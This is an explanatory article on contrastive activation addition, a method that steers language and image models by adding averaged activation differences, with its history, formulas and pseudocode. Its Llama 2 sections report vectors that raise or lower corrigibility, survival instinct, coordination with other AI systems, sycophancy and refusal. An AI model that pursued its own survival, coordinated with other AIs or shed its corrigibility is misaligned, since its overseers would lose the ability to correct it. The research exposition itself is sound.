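# Contrastive activation addition: steering language models and image diffusion models by shifting their activations

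## What does it mean to steer a generative model through its activations?

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is a technique for controlling what a generative model produces without retraining it or rewording the prompt. A generative model is a neural network that makes new text or images. It turns its input into vectors (ordered lists of numbers), layer after layer, and computes its output from the last of them. CAA changes these vectors partway through. The user collects examples that show a concept, such as a smile, and examples that are as similar as possible but lack it. The user then averages the difference between the vectors that the two kinds of example produce inside the network, and adds that average, scaled up or down, to the vectors of later runs. Researchers first used CAA on language models and then applied it to models that generate images from text prompts.

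A network's activations are the vectors inside it as it runs. Steering a model through its activations means changing those vectors during a run so that the output changes in a chosen way. This leaves the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, unchanged, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights and prompting changes the input. Steering also allows finer control over strength than adding or removing a word in a prompt, because one can multiply a vector by any number, such as 0.5 or 10.

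### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, first looks up a vector of 1,600 numbers for each token, then revises these vectors through 48 layers, also called transformer blocks. In each block, attention moves information between token positions, so the vector for "it" can take in information from the noun "it" refers to. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Attention and the feed-forward network each add their output to the existing vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. In steering, "activation" usually means the residual-stream vector at one layer for one token.

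After the last block the model converts the final vector into probabilities. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step in compact form:

Pr(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

Here λ(x) is the vector the network builds for the text x, and γ(y) is a fixed vector for each candidate token y. Adding a vector v to λ(x) at this last point multiplies each token's weight by exp(v · γ(y)), so tokens whose vectors point the same way as v become more likely at the expense of the rest. If one adds v at layer 16 instead, some thirty more blocks process the sum and attention spreads it to other positions. No simple formula predicts the result, so one has to run the model to find out.

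### Inside an image diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Its developers add random noise to captioned images and train a network to predict that noise. To make a new picture, a text encoder, which is also a trained network, converts the prompt into vectors, roughly one per token. The image starts as pure noise, and at each denoising step the network predicts the noise and a sampling rule removes part of it. Most systems do this on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, because this takes less computation than working on pixels. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) describes how these latent diffusion models turn a noisy latent into a clean one step by step. A decoder then expands the clean latent into a full picture.

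A diffusion model runs the same network at every step, often dozens of times for one image, so shifting its activations requires choosing steps as well as layers and positions. Broad content forms in the early steps and fine detail in the late ones, so Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) edit only the early steps in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*.

Most image diffusion models use either a U-Net or a diffusion transformer as the denoiser. A U-Net is mainly convolutional. It shrinks the image to a small grid, called the bottleneck, processes it there and expands it again, while skip connections carry detail directly from the shrinking half to the expanding half. In *CASL* (2026), a study of concept editing, the bottleneck has 8 by 8 positions with 512 numbers each. A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into patches and passes them through a stack of blocks, much as a language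 model passes tokens. It has a residual stream but no comparable bottleneck, so *Latent Space Editing in Transformer-Based Flow Matching* (2023) doubts that editing methods built around the U-Net's bottleneck carry over to transformer denoisers.

The prompt enters many of these networks through cross-attention. Each cross-attention layer computes a weighted mixture of the prompt's token vectors for each image patch and adds the result to that patch's activation. Some newer diffusion transformers instead process text and image tokens together in the same attention layer.

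Text-to-image systems commonly strengthen the prompt's influence with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training the developers blank out the caption at random for some of the images, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At each denoising step the sampler runs it both ways and combines the predictions:

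ε̃ = ε(x_t, ∅) + s · (ε(x_t, y) − ε(x_t, ∅))

In this formula, x_t is the noisy latent at step t, y is the prompt, ∅ is the empty prompt, and s is the guidance scale. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) uses this form; Ho and Salimans write the same rule with w = s − 1. At s = 1, the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Larger values move the result further from the unprompted prediction, which improves individual images but makes a batch less varied.

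Guidance resembles steering in that it adds a scaled difference between two runs to a baseline. But guidance changes the network's output rather than its activations, and the sampler recomputes the difference for every image at every step, whereas a steering vector comes from earlier runs on other inputs.

To save time, developers can distill a diffusion model, which means retraining it to reach in one or a few steps what the original reaches in many, often with the effect of guidance built in. This leaves few steps at which to intervene, and probably less chance for later steps to correct a bad shift.

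### Measuring what changed in an image

Experiments on image steering lean on a few automatic measures, each with its own blind spot.

The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between an image's vector and a text's vector, both computed by CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The score doesn't measure whether the image is well made or whether anything the text leaves out has changed. It also responds weakly to counts and word order, so "a cube on a sphere" and "a sphere on a cube" may score about the same for a given image.

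The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images using features computed by an image classifier. If the features of each set have mean μ and covariance Σ, FID equals ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½). Because it compares whole sets, FID cannot show what happened to any single image. For example, if a set had as many cats as dogs and steering turned every cat into a dog and every dog into a cat, FID would hardly change.

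LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures how different two images look. It compares a trained network's features for the two images at each position, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. It does not distinguish wanted from unwanted changes, so a successful edit of the whole image and a ruined image can both score high.

### Concepts as directions

In *Activation Addition* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues raised an objection to their own method, that adding numbers to an intermediate memory location would produce garbage in most computer programs. They answered it with the linear representation hypothesis. An activation in GPT-2 XL can be treated as a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions. Under this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, so moving the point along the direction makes the concept more present and moving it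 back makes it less present.

The term "linear representation hypothesis" appeared in 11 new papers in 2023 and 447 in 2025, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), which credits a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with popularising it. The survey also criticises researchers for often assuming the hypothesis without testing it. The strong version covers every feature a network uses, and known counterexamples count against it, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version covers only some features and is hard to refute, because a failure for one concept doesn't show that it fails for others. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same.

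Steering depends on what Lee and colleagues list as the intervention form. If ℓ is an activation, v the direction for a concept m, and α a positive number, then

Pr(m = 1 | ℓ + αv) > Pr(m = 1 | ℓ)

or in words, adding the direction makes the concept likelier to appear. There is also a measurement form, on which a linear probe (a weighted sum of the activation's numbers) can read the concept off. Park and colleagues showed in 2024 that the two forms agree under a suitable choice of inner product, the rule for measuring angles between vectors. That would license a convenient practice: find a direction by looking at where examples differ, then push along it.

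If all of this held, one vector, computed once, would work on any input. Doubling it would roughly double the effect, reversing its sign would remove the concept, and adding two vectors would change two concepts at once. If the directions for different concepts were also at right angles, a shift along one would leave the others alone. This last condition is doubtful, because a space of 1,600 dimensions has room for only 1,600 directions at exact right angles, and a language model presumably needs far more concepts than that. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes the usual conjecture, called superposition, that networks pack in extra features along almost-perpendicular directions, with some interference between them. If so, we should expect a little collateral change (any change to outputs that steering was not meant to affect) even if the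 hypothesis is true.

The theory also has a gap. The proofs by Park and colleagues, like related ones, apply to the last layer, just before the model turns its vector into token probabilities, but steering usually happens in the middle layers. The evidence for those layers is experimental and depends on how one defines the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Nanda and colleagues probed a small GPT trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for "black stone" against "white stone" reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 percent. The information was in the activations along a straight line, but under a description the experimenters had not tried first. Someone choosing examples for a steering vector could likewise miss a direction by defining the concept differently from the way the model represents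 it.

### From word arithmetic to activation addition

The best-known evidence for directions dates from 2013, before today's language models. Mikolov and colleagues found that they could do rough arithmetic with the vectors a network had learned for single words. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". But the arithmetic works only for some analogies. Lee and colleagues note that with GloVe, a later set of word vectors, it gave the right answer for 75 percent of analogies on one test and under 30 percent on a larger one.

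Image researchers took up the idea within two years. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, cited word arithmetic as their inspiration and tried it on a model that encodes a face as a latent vector and decodes it back. They took the mean vector of all faces with an attribute, subtracted the mean of all faces without it, and added the difference to other faces. Eyeglasses and fringes appeared in the right places. They also warned that when attributes tend to occur together, such as heavy makeup and lipstick, the vector for one would also include the other.

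White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, ran into this problem with a "smile vector". Using it to remove a smile from a face also made the face look more male. Smiling women made up 31 percent of the dataset and smiling men 17 percent, while unsmiling faces were split almost evenly between the sexes, so subtracting the unsmiling mean from the smiling mean captured sex as well as smiling. White repeated some of the images to balance the two attributes and recomputed the means, which removed the side effect.

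A vector for removing blur also brightened the pictures, apparently because the people who labelled the dataset had tended to call dark photographs blurry. This was harder to correct because the dataset had no brightness label to balance against. So White artificially blurred a large set of images and took the difference between the means of the blurred and original versions. The two sets now differed only in blur, and the brightening disappeared. Contrast pairs in CAA use the same principle. White also used the smile vector to classify faces, scoring each one by the dot product of its latent vector with the smile vector. The score classified 87 percent of faces correctly in one type of model and 68 percent in another, so a direction that produces striking edits can still be a mediocre detector.

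Kwon and colleagues found that such arithmetic works in diffusion models when applied to the bottleneck activations of the U-Net, a space they named h-space. Diffusion models had seemed to lack such a space, since an image passes through many noisy stages and editing those directly tends to distort it. Shifting the predicted noise has little effect either. Each denoising step uses that noise to compute both an estimate of the finished image and a term that points back towards the current noisy one, and the changes to the two almost cancel. They therefore added a shift Δh to the bottleneck activations and let it affect only the estimate of the finished image.

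On models of faces, dogs, churches and bedrooms, the shifts behaved much as the linear hypothesis predicts. The same Δh had the same effect on different images, scaling it scaled the change, and combining shifts combined their effects. A smile shift also worked in reverse, though training had never covered the negative direction. Eighty people compared the results with those of DiffusionCLIP, a method that fine-tunes the whole model. They preferred the bottleneck edits about 95 percent of the time for ordinary facial attributes and about 63 percent of the time for changes outside the training data, such as turning a face into a painting.

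These models took no text prompt, however, and Kwon and colleagues found the directions by optimisation rather than averaging. They adjusted the shift until CLIP detected the wanted change, and in most experiments a small network computed the shift separately for each image. A few months later, in March 2023, *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) already used the arithmetic of CAA in an image model, averaging the differences between paired bottleneck activations with and without an attribute such as a smile.

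Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, turned to a model that does take prompts, Stable Diffusion, and to a different place in it. They worked on the score, the gradient of the log-probability of a noisy image given the prompt, which is the network's noise prediction up to a scale factor. A concept in their framework is a subspace, meaning a set of one or more directions. To find the subspace for sex, they take the difference between the scores for "a man" and "a woman". They then edit by replacement:

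s_edit = (I − P) · s(original prompt) + P · s(new prompt)

The matrix P keeps only the part of a score that lies in the concept's subspace, and I − P keeps the rest. The edit therefore replaces the original prompt's contribution to the concept with the new value, whereas plain addition sums the two.

The difference showed in a test on 49 unlikely combinations of subject and style, such as a nuclear power plant as a Baroque painting. Ten raters preferred concept algebra 47.6 percent of the time, a method that simply adds the style's score 16.4 percent, and direct prompting 16.2 percent. In the remaining fifth of cases, they judged every image bad. Wang and colleagues also explained that concept algebra should fail when the concepts don't affect separate aspects of the image. Sex and species are an example, because the features that mark a male deer, such as antlers, differ from those that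 mark a man, and the edit did fail in that case. The method also takes more computation, because it runs the network extra times for the reference prompts at every denoising step. Wang and colleagues suggested that applying the idea to the bottleneck activations would save much of that computation.

By 2022, researchers had steered frozen language models by adding vectors to their activations, but they found each vector by gradient descent. Turner and colleagues' activation addition instead computes the vector from one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They pad the prompts to the same number of tokens, run GPT-2 XL on each, record the residual stream at a chosen layer, and subtract one recording from the other. They multiply the difference by a coefficient c, with an absolute value typically between 3 and 15, add the result to the activations of the user's prompt at the same layer,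 and let the model continue running. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with disgust, and the steered model continued with a declaration of love.

The most thorough test used a weaker vector, the activations for "weddings" minus those for a blank, with c = 1. Turner and colleagues had the model continue a neutral sentence about walking up to a friend, 200 times for each layer. At the sixth layer, which worked best, more than 90 percent of continuations contained a wedding-related word, against about 2 percent without steering. In a separate test on web documents, the vector improved the model's predictions of text about weddings and left its predictions of other text about as good as before. To look for side effects, they gave the steered model 29,774 fill-in questions of general knowledge, and the chance of finding the right answer among its top guesses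 barely changed. That result is reassuring for one mild vector and one-word answers, but it is little evidence about strong vectors or long texts, and they reported that they did not understand when large coefficients damage a model's abilities.

They took the success as experimental evidence for the linear hypothesis, stronger than a probe can give, because adding the direction changes what the model does. The result shows that pushing along one direction is enough to bring weddings into the text, but the model may also represent the concept in other directions.

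Turner and colleagues cite the smile vectors as a precedent. By then the idea had moved from words to faces and back to text, and CAA later applied it to image models again. The clear weakness of their version was that it used a single pair of prompts, which differ not only in the intended concept but also in their wording, word order and sometimes length. They had to search for pairs that worked, along with the layer and the coefficient, and they listed pairs that failed. CAA keeps the subtraction but averages it over many pairs, so the incidental differences in any one pair have less effect.

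## How does contrastive activation addition compute and apply its vector?

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced CAA on Llama 2 Chat, Meta's family of open conversational language models. Later papers often cite the published version as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), using the first author's earlier surname. CAA builds each vector from hundreds of contrast pairs in one fixed format.

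### From a question to a vector

Each pair of prompts starts from a multiple-choice question with two answers, one showing a behaviour and the other its opposite. For example, one question about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction from humans, is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Answer (A) is to consent and answer (B) is to refuse. Both prompts contain the question and both options, but the positive prompt ends with "(A)" and the negative prompt ends with "(B)".

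The researchers run the model on both prompts and record the residual stream at the answer letter in a chosen layer. The prompts are identical up to that letter, and attention in these models does not draw on later tokens, so the activations cannot differ before it.

The model's activations at a single answer letter can reflect something like corrigibility, because to predict what comes after the letter, the model has to take account of the answer it stands for. Panickssery and colleagues checked this by letting the model continue after each answer, and it typically went on to justify the choice. In one example, a devout Sikh asks which of two statements about Sikh teaching the model agrees with more. After the sycophantic answer (the one that tells users what they want to hear), the model continued with complete agreement, but after the other answer it pointed out that there are many spiritual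 paths.

The steering vector for layer L is the mean difference over the dataset D:

v_L = (1/|D|) · Σ [ a_L(p, c₊) − a_L(p, c₋) ]

Here p is a question, c₊ and c₋ are the letters of the positive and negative answers, and a_L is the activation at the letter. The datasets ranged from 290 pairs for corrigibility to 1,000 each for sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). Most questions came from a collection the AI company Anthropic had used to test models for risky behaviour, and GPT-4 wrote the ones on hallucination and refusal. Computing one vector took about five minutes on a single graphics processor.

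The mean of the differences between paired activations equals the mean positive activation minus the mean negative one, so the vector can be computed either way. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) gives the general method in the second form, with two sets of examples that need not match one to one. Pairing does not change the arithmetic, but it helps because both sets then contain exactly the same questions, and whatever a question's topic and wording contribute to both averages cancels out.

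### What averaging cancels and what it leaves in

Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of the 4,096 in Llama 2 7B, the version with 7 billion parameters, and suppose the concept affected only the first. Three pairs give the differences (2.2, 0.1), (1.8, −0.3) and (2.0, 0.2). Then

v = ( (2.2 + 1.8 + 2.0)/3, (0.1 − 0.3 + 0.2)/3 ) = (2.0, 0.0)

The first number rises by about 2 in every pair, so the average keeps that change. The second rises in two pairs and falls in one, and these changes cancel. The middle pair alone would give a vector of (1.8, −0.3), which would needlessly shift the second number every time. Steering multiplies v by a chosen strength and adds the result to the activation. For an activation of (1.0, 3.0), a strength of 1 gives (3.0, 3.0), 0.5 gives (2.0, 3.0), and −1 gives (−1.0, 3.0).

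Unrelated variation won't cancel this neatly in real data. If the variation in one number is random and independent across pairs, with standard deviation σ, averaging N pairs leaves an error of about σ/√N. That is 0.11σ for 80 pairs and 0.03σ for 1,000, so most of the gain comes early. Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, did find diminishing returns from around 80 examples.

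However, using more pairs does not cancel out a feature that changes along with the concept in every pair. Suppose the positive answer were always the longer one, and length added 0.5 to the second number. The differences would become (2.2, 0.6), (1.8, 0.2) and (2.0, 0.7), with a mean of (2.0, 0.5), and adding more such pairs would not remove the 0.5. White's smile vector had this flaw until White balanced the examples.

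In CAA, the answer letter is an obvious potential confound. If (A) were always the positive answer, the vector would contain the difference between the tokens "A" and "B" as well as the behaviour. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, therefore randomised which letter was positive. Suppose the letter adds 10 to some number when the positive answer is (A) and subtracts 10 when it is (B). An even split averages to 0, but a 60 to 40 split in favour of (A) leaves 2, as much as the concept itself contributes in the example above.

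Even with the answer letters balanced, Tan and colleagues found that their vectors often steered better on questions where the positive answer had one particular letter. That letter varied by dataset and was (B) for one on corrigibility and (A) for one on self-awareness. They suspect that the vectors encode incidental features such as the answer letter. Alternatively, the letters may have cancelled out in the vector, and the later layers may respond unequally to the same shift.

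The format of the prompts can also affect the vector. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors often pointed in different directions, though no type clearly steered better than the rest. A vector that captured only the behaviour should not depend on the format, so each of these probably encodes some of its prompt format or captures only part of the behaviour.

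Averaging can also cancel an effect the user wanted to keep. If a concept raises a number in half the pairs and lowers it in the other half, the mean can be zero even though every pair shows a large effect. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which applies steering to a neural network that generates particle-physics data, raises this objection to the mean difference. Users can check for the problem in advance by measuring how closely the pair differences agree in direction, usually with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the two-dimensional example, every pair scores above 0.98 against the mean. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors steered behaviours with higher agreement more reliably.

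Im and Li (2025) prove in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that the mean difference is the best constant shift, under squared error, for bringing negative activations h₋ close to their positive partners h₊. The best fixed vector v minimizes the average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖². Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives v = E(h₊ − h₋), which is the mean difference. The theorem applies only to matching activations and doesn't prove anything about the text the model then writes.

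### Choosing the scale, the layer and the multiplier

The raw vectors for different behaviours differ in length, so Panickssery and colleagues normalise them across behaviours before applying a multiplier. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, writes out a version of this step:

ṽ_b = (m / ‖v_b‖) · v_b

Here ‖v_b‖ is the length of the vector for behaviour b, and m is the average length over all the behaviours at that layer. If there were only two behaviours, with vectors of lengths 2 and 4, both vectors would be rescaled to length 3. A multiplier of 1 then shifts activations by the same distance for every behaviour, but it no longer moves the average negative activation exactly onto the average positive one.

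Panickssery and colleagues did not normalise the vectors across layers, because the length of the residual stream grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer and they wanted to keep each layer's natural scale. Without this normalisation, multipliers are hard to compare between layers or models. Raj therefore also reports the relative strength, η = |α| · m / r, where α is the multiplier, m is the length of the vector before scaling, and r is the average length of the unsteered residual stream at that layer. A value of 0.2 means that the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical activation.

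To choose the layer, Panickssery and colleagues built a vector at every layer, steered with multipliers of 1 and −1, and checked which layer most changed the answers to 50 held-out questions per behaviour. In the 7B model, which has 32 layers, layer 13 and its neighbours had the largest effect. In the 13B model, it was usually layer 14 or 15. They then tried other multipliers at the chosen layer.

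They concede that this order could skew the choice, because a layer that works best at half strength may score worse than others at full strength. They also chose the layer on held-out test questions, which can inflate the reported effect. To deal with both problems, Raj sweeps all layers at multipliers of 1 and −1, tests a window of nine layers with multipliers from −2 to 2 on questions reserved for this choice, and then measures the effect on fresh questions. The average effect hardly fell there, so the original sweep probably inflated it only slightly.

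The best layer depends on the model. Raj found that the best layers were 11 to 13 in Llama 2 7B, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1 8B and 13 to 15 in Mistral 7B, which all have 32 layers, but 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28. The middle of the network is therefore only a sensible first guess. Im and Li compared four places to read the activation within a layer, such as directly after attention, and found that the residual stream at the end of the block tended to work best.

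No theory determines the multiplier, so users choose it by trial and error. Panickssery and colleagues used 1 and −1 for their sweeps and 2 and −2 for their sample texts. They avoided larger multipliers because they made the writing worse.

### Adding the vector during generation

Steering begins once the user's prompt has ended. From there on, at every token position t, the program replaces the activation h at layer L with h + αv and lets the remaining layers run as usual. A positive α steers towards the behaviour and a negative α away from it. The activations of the prompt itself stay as they were. In pseudocode:

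```
# Build the vector: once per behaviour, at layer L
total = 0
for question, pos, neg in dataset:
    h_pos = activation at layer L, at the letter, for question + "(pos)"
    h_neg = activation at layer L, at the letter, for question + "(neg)"
    total = total + (h_pos - h_neg)
v = total / number of pairs
v = v * (mean length over behaviours at L) / length(v)

# Steer: on any new prompt, with multiplier alpha
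for each token position t after the prompt:
    h[L, t] = h[L, t] + alpha * v
    run the remaining layers and choose the next token
```

The second loop uses a fixed v, which does not depend on the prompt, on what the model has written so far, or on whether the answer would have shown the behaviour anyway. Every steered activation at layer L therefore moves the same distance in the same direction, and the difference between any two of them stays the same. The effect on the output still varies from prompt to prompt because the later layers are not linear. The same shift may not suit inputs that needed no change, and this concern becomes pressing with images.

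### What the vector encodes

A vector can change the model's answers without representing the intended behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues checked for this in several ways, first by examining the activations that go into the average. They plotted each dataset's activations in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The points always separated by answer letter, (A) or (B). They also separated by behaviour, but only from about a third of the way through the layers, and often suddenly. For refusal in the 7B model, the points don't group by behaviour at layer 9 but clearly do at layer 10. This is consistent with layer 13 being the best layer to steer. The plots are a rough guide, though, because a behaviour could be present at an earlier layer along a direction that the two dimensions leave out.

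They also compared the vectors with the activations of individual tokens in ordinary replies. In a reply that declines to help someone break into a friend's Instagram account, the words "I cannot help" had a positive component along the refusal vector, and the words describing the break-in had a negative one. In a reply about whether to have a small cake now or a larger one later, "just a small one now" had a positive component along the vector for myopic reward, the preference for immediate gains. So the vectors respond to meaning in ordinary text, even though they were computed at answer letters. However, the evidence consists of passages coloured to show these components, with no error rate like the one White gave for the smile vector.

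Panickssery and colleagues also took the vectors from layer 13 of the 7B model and added them at other layers. The vectors still worked, at some earlier layers even better than at layer 13, but their effect dropped steeply around layer 17. The researchers conclude that the direction represents the behaviour generally and is not specific to one layer. They suggest that by layer 17 the model may already have used the information for further processing, so changing it comes too late. The growth of the residual stream may account for part of the pattern, because a vector of fixed length is larger relative to the stream at early layers than at late ones. But this growth is gradual and would not by itself produce a sudden drop.

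Vectors from the Llama 2 base model, which was trained only to predict text, also steered Llama 2 Chat, which Meta made by training the base model further on human ratings of its answers. The effect was strongest between layers 10 and 15. The two models' own vectors grew less alike with depth, apart from a peak in similarity between layers 7 and 15. The later training seems to have left these middle layers largely unchanged, and the directions that CAA finds there already existed in the base model.

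Raj added a control for the averaging step that used the same pairs and procedure but swapped the positive and negative answers in each pair with probability one half. The resulting vectors had almost no effect on the behaviour, and neither did random vectors of the same length. The effect therefore depends on the labels, not just on the vector's length. But random swapping removes both the intended concept and anything else that happened to vary with the labels, so only better-matched pairs can separate the two.

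### How CAA differs from its closest relatives

Activation addition differs from CAA in using only one pair of prompts and in where it adds the vector. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, a later version of the activation addition paper, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) keep a separate difference for each token position of the two prompts. They add this short sequence to the activations of the user's prompt, usually at its start, so it affects later text only through attention to the altered positions. CAA doesn't change the prompt's activations and adds the same vector at each new token.

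Other methods replace the mean with a principal component. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) records activations while the model processes texts that differ in some concept, such as honesty, and finds the main direction in the differences between pairs. This direction can be far from the mean difference, because principal component analysis normally starts by subtracting the mean, which is what CAA keeps. In the two-dimensional example, subtracting the mean leaves (0.2, 0.1), (−0.2, −0.3) and (0.0, 0.2), which vary most along (0.57, 0.82), about 55 degrees away from the concept's direction. Im and Li point out that if all the pairs had the same difference, the ideal case for steering, nothing would remain after the subtraction and the component would be undefined.

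The principal component depends on how the activations are centered. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers a variant that subtracts each pair's midpoint from its two activations, which turns each difference d into the two points d/2 and −d/2. Their overall mean is zero, so subtracting it doesn't remove the concept direction, and in the example the main component falls within half a degree of (1, 0). Choices like this may explain why Panickssery and colleagues could cite earlier work in which the two methods gave similar vectors, while Im and Li found that the positive and negative activations for corrigibility separated almost at right angles to the principal component. Unlike the mean difference, the component has no inherent sign or length in either variant. Because v and −v fit the data equally well, *EasySteer* compares the average projections of the positive and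 negative examples to decide which way the component should point.

Inference-time intervention, from Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, works on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. To make the model LLaMA-7B more truthful, they trained a linear probe on the output of every head to tell true answers from false ones. The best head reached 83.3 percent accuracy, and many did no better than chance. They then shifted only the top-ranked heads, 48 in the setting they chose, each by

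α · σ · θ

where θ is the head's truthful direction, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and α is the strength. CAA needs no search for heads, since it acts on the whole residual stream at one layer.

Im and Li class inference-time intervention as a method that steers with a classifier's weights, and in their multiple-choice tests the mean difference beat that approach on all seven behaviours. But Li and colleagues had tried both directions. The vector from the mean of the false activations to the mean of the true ones worked better than the classifier's weights, and they used it for their main results. In its usual form, then, inference-time intervention finds a direction the same way CAA does, but differs in where it applies the shift and how it scales it. Its shift is also constant, like CAA's. However many heads it changes, the changes add up to one fixed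 vector per layer, which Li and colleagues could write permanently into the model's bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output whatever the input. A CAA vector could be written into the bias terms too, but it would then also shift the prompt's activations.

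## How well does it work on language models, and at what cost?

In the original 2023 experiments, CAA shifted most of the behaviours it targeted in Llama 2 Chat and seemed to do little harm. Later studies reproduced the average effect, but found that CAA often shifts behaviour the wrong way on individual inputs, that its effect weakens in open-ended writing, and that it does more harm on tests the original experiments did not include.

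### The original tests on Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours, including survival instinct (a preference for staying in operation) and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. For each behaviour, they used 50 held-out questions and recorded the probability the model assigned to the answer that showed the behaviour. The table lists the average probabilities for the 13B model, steered at layer 13. In the last two columns, the model also had a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) to show the behaviour.

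| Behaviour | Multiplier −1 | 0 | +1 | System prompt, 0 | System prompt, +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Myopic reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
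| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Without a system prompt, subtracting the vector lowered all seven scores, and adding it raised every score except sycophancy, which fell from 0.63 to 0.60. A drop of 0.03 on 50 questions may be noise, but adding the vector clearly failed to raise the score.

The vector alone beat the system prompt alone on four behaviours and lost on three. Using both gave the highest score on five of the seven. The vector could also cancel a prompt's effect. With the prompt for corrigibility in place, a multiplier of −1 lowered the score from 0.79 to 0.54, slightly below the model's score with no prompt. Panickssery and colleagues concede that better prompts might have had a larger effect, since they tried only a few.

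They also compared CAA with fine-tuning, training the 7B model for one pass over the same multiple-choice questions. This time the models answered open-ended questions, and GPT-4 scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, on a scale up to 10. Steering alone raised myopic reward from 1.65 to 4.38 and corrigibility from 2.82 to 4.70, but left refusal unchanged at 4.62. Fine-tuning alone scored higher than steering alone on five of the seven behaviours, even though the researchers had not optimised its settings. But the model fine-tuned to be sycophantic scored 0.00 on sycophancy, below both the original model (0.58) and the steered one (1.26).

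Adding the vector to the fine-tuned model raised its myopic reward score from 3.50 to 6.16 but lowered its refusal score from 5.34 to 4.42. Both GPT-4 and human readers noticed that large multipliers made the text worse. The researchers suspected that steering every token limits how strong the steering can be, and suggested steering fewer tokens.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

An average over 50 questions can rise while many individual answers get worse. If a vector raises the probability of the intended answer by 0.3 on six questions out of ten and lowers it by 0.2 on the other four, the average rises by 0.1. Tan and colleagues therefore measured the effect on each question separately, using 40 datasets and two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

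For each question, they subtracted the logit of the negative answer from that of the positive one, where logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. They repeated this at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is the question's steerability. For example, if the difference rises from 1 to 3 as the multiplier goes from −1 to 1, the slope is 1. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the intended answer.

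Every dataset had some questions with negative slopes, and in several datasets they made up almost half. For myopic reward, one of the original seven behaviours, the slopes fell into two clusters. The bias towards one answer letter and a similar bias between "Yes" and "No" explained some of the variation, but much remained unexplained.

Braun and colleagues also found that all seven of their prompt formats worked on average but often had the opposite effect on single inputs. In a later study of 36 datasets, Braun found that steering was more reliable where the positive and negative activations were further apart along the steering vector. Braun concludes that a single straight direction is too simple for many behaviours. Tan and colleagues found that largely the same datasets were easy to steer in both of their models, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so the problem seems to lie more in the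 behaviour and its examples than in any one model.

### New prompts, new topics and free text

Tan and colleagues then added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, but steered with vectors built without those instructions. Steering generally still worked well on the datasets where it had worked well before, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, though the effect was weaker on average. Vectors transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the instructions. This is a problem because users often want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

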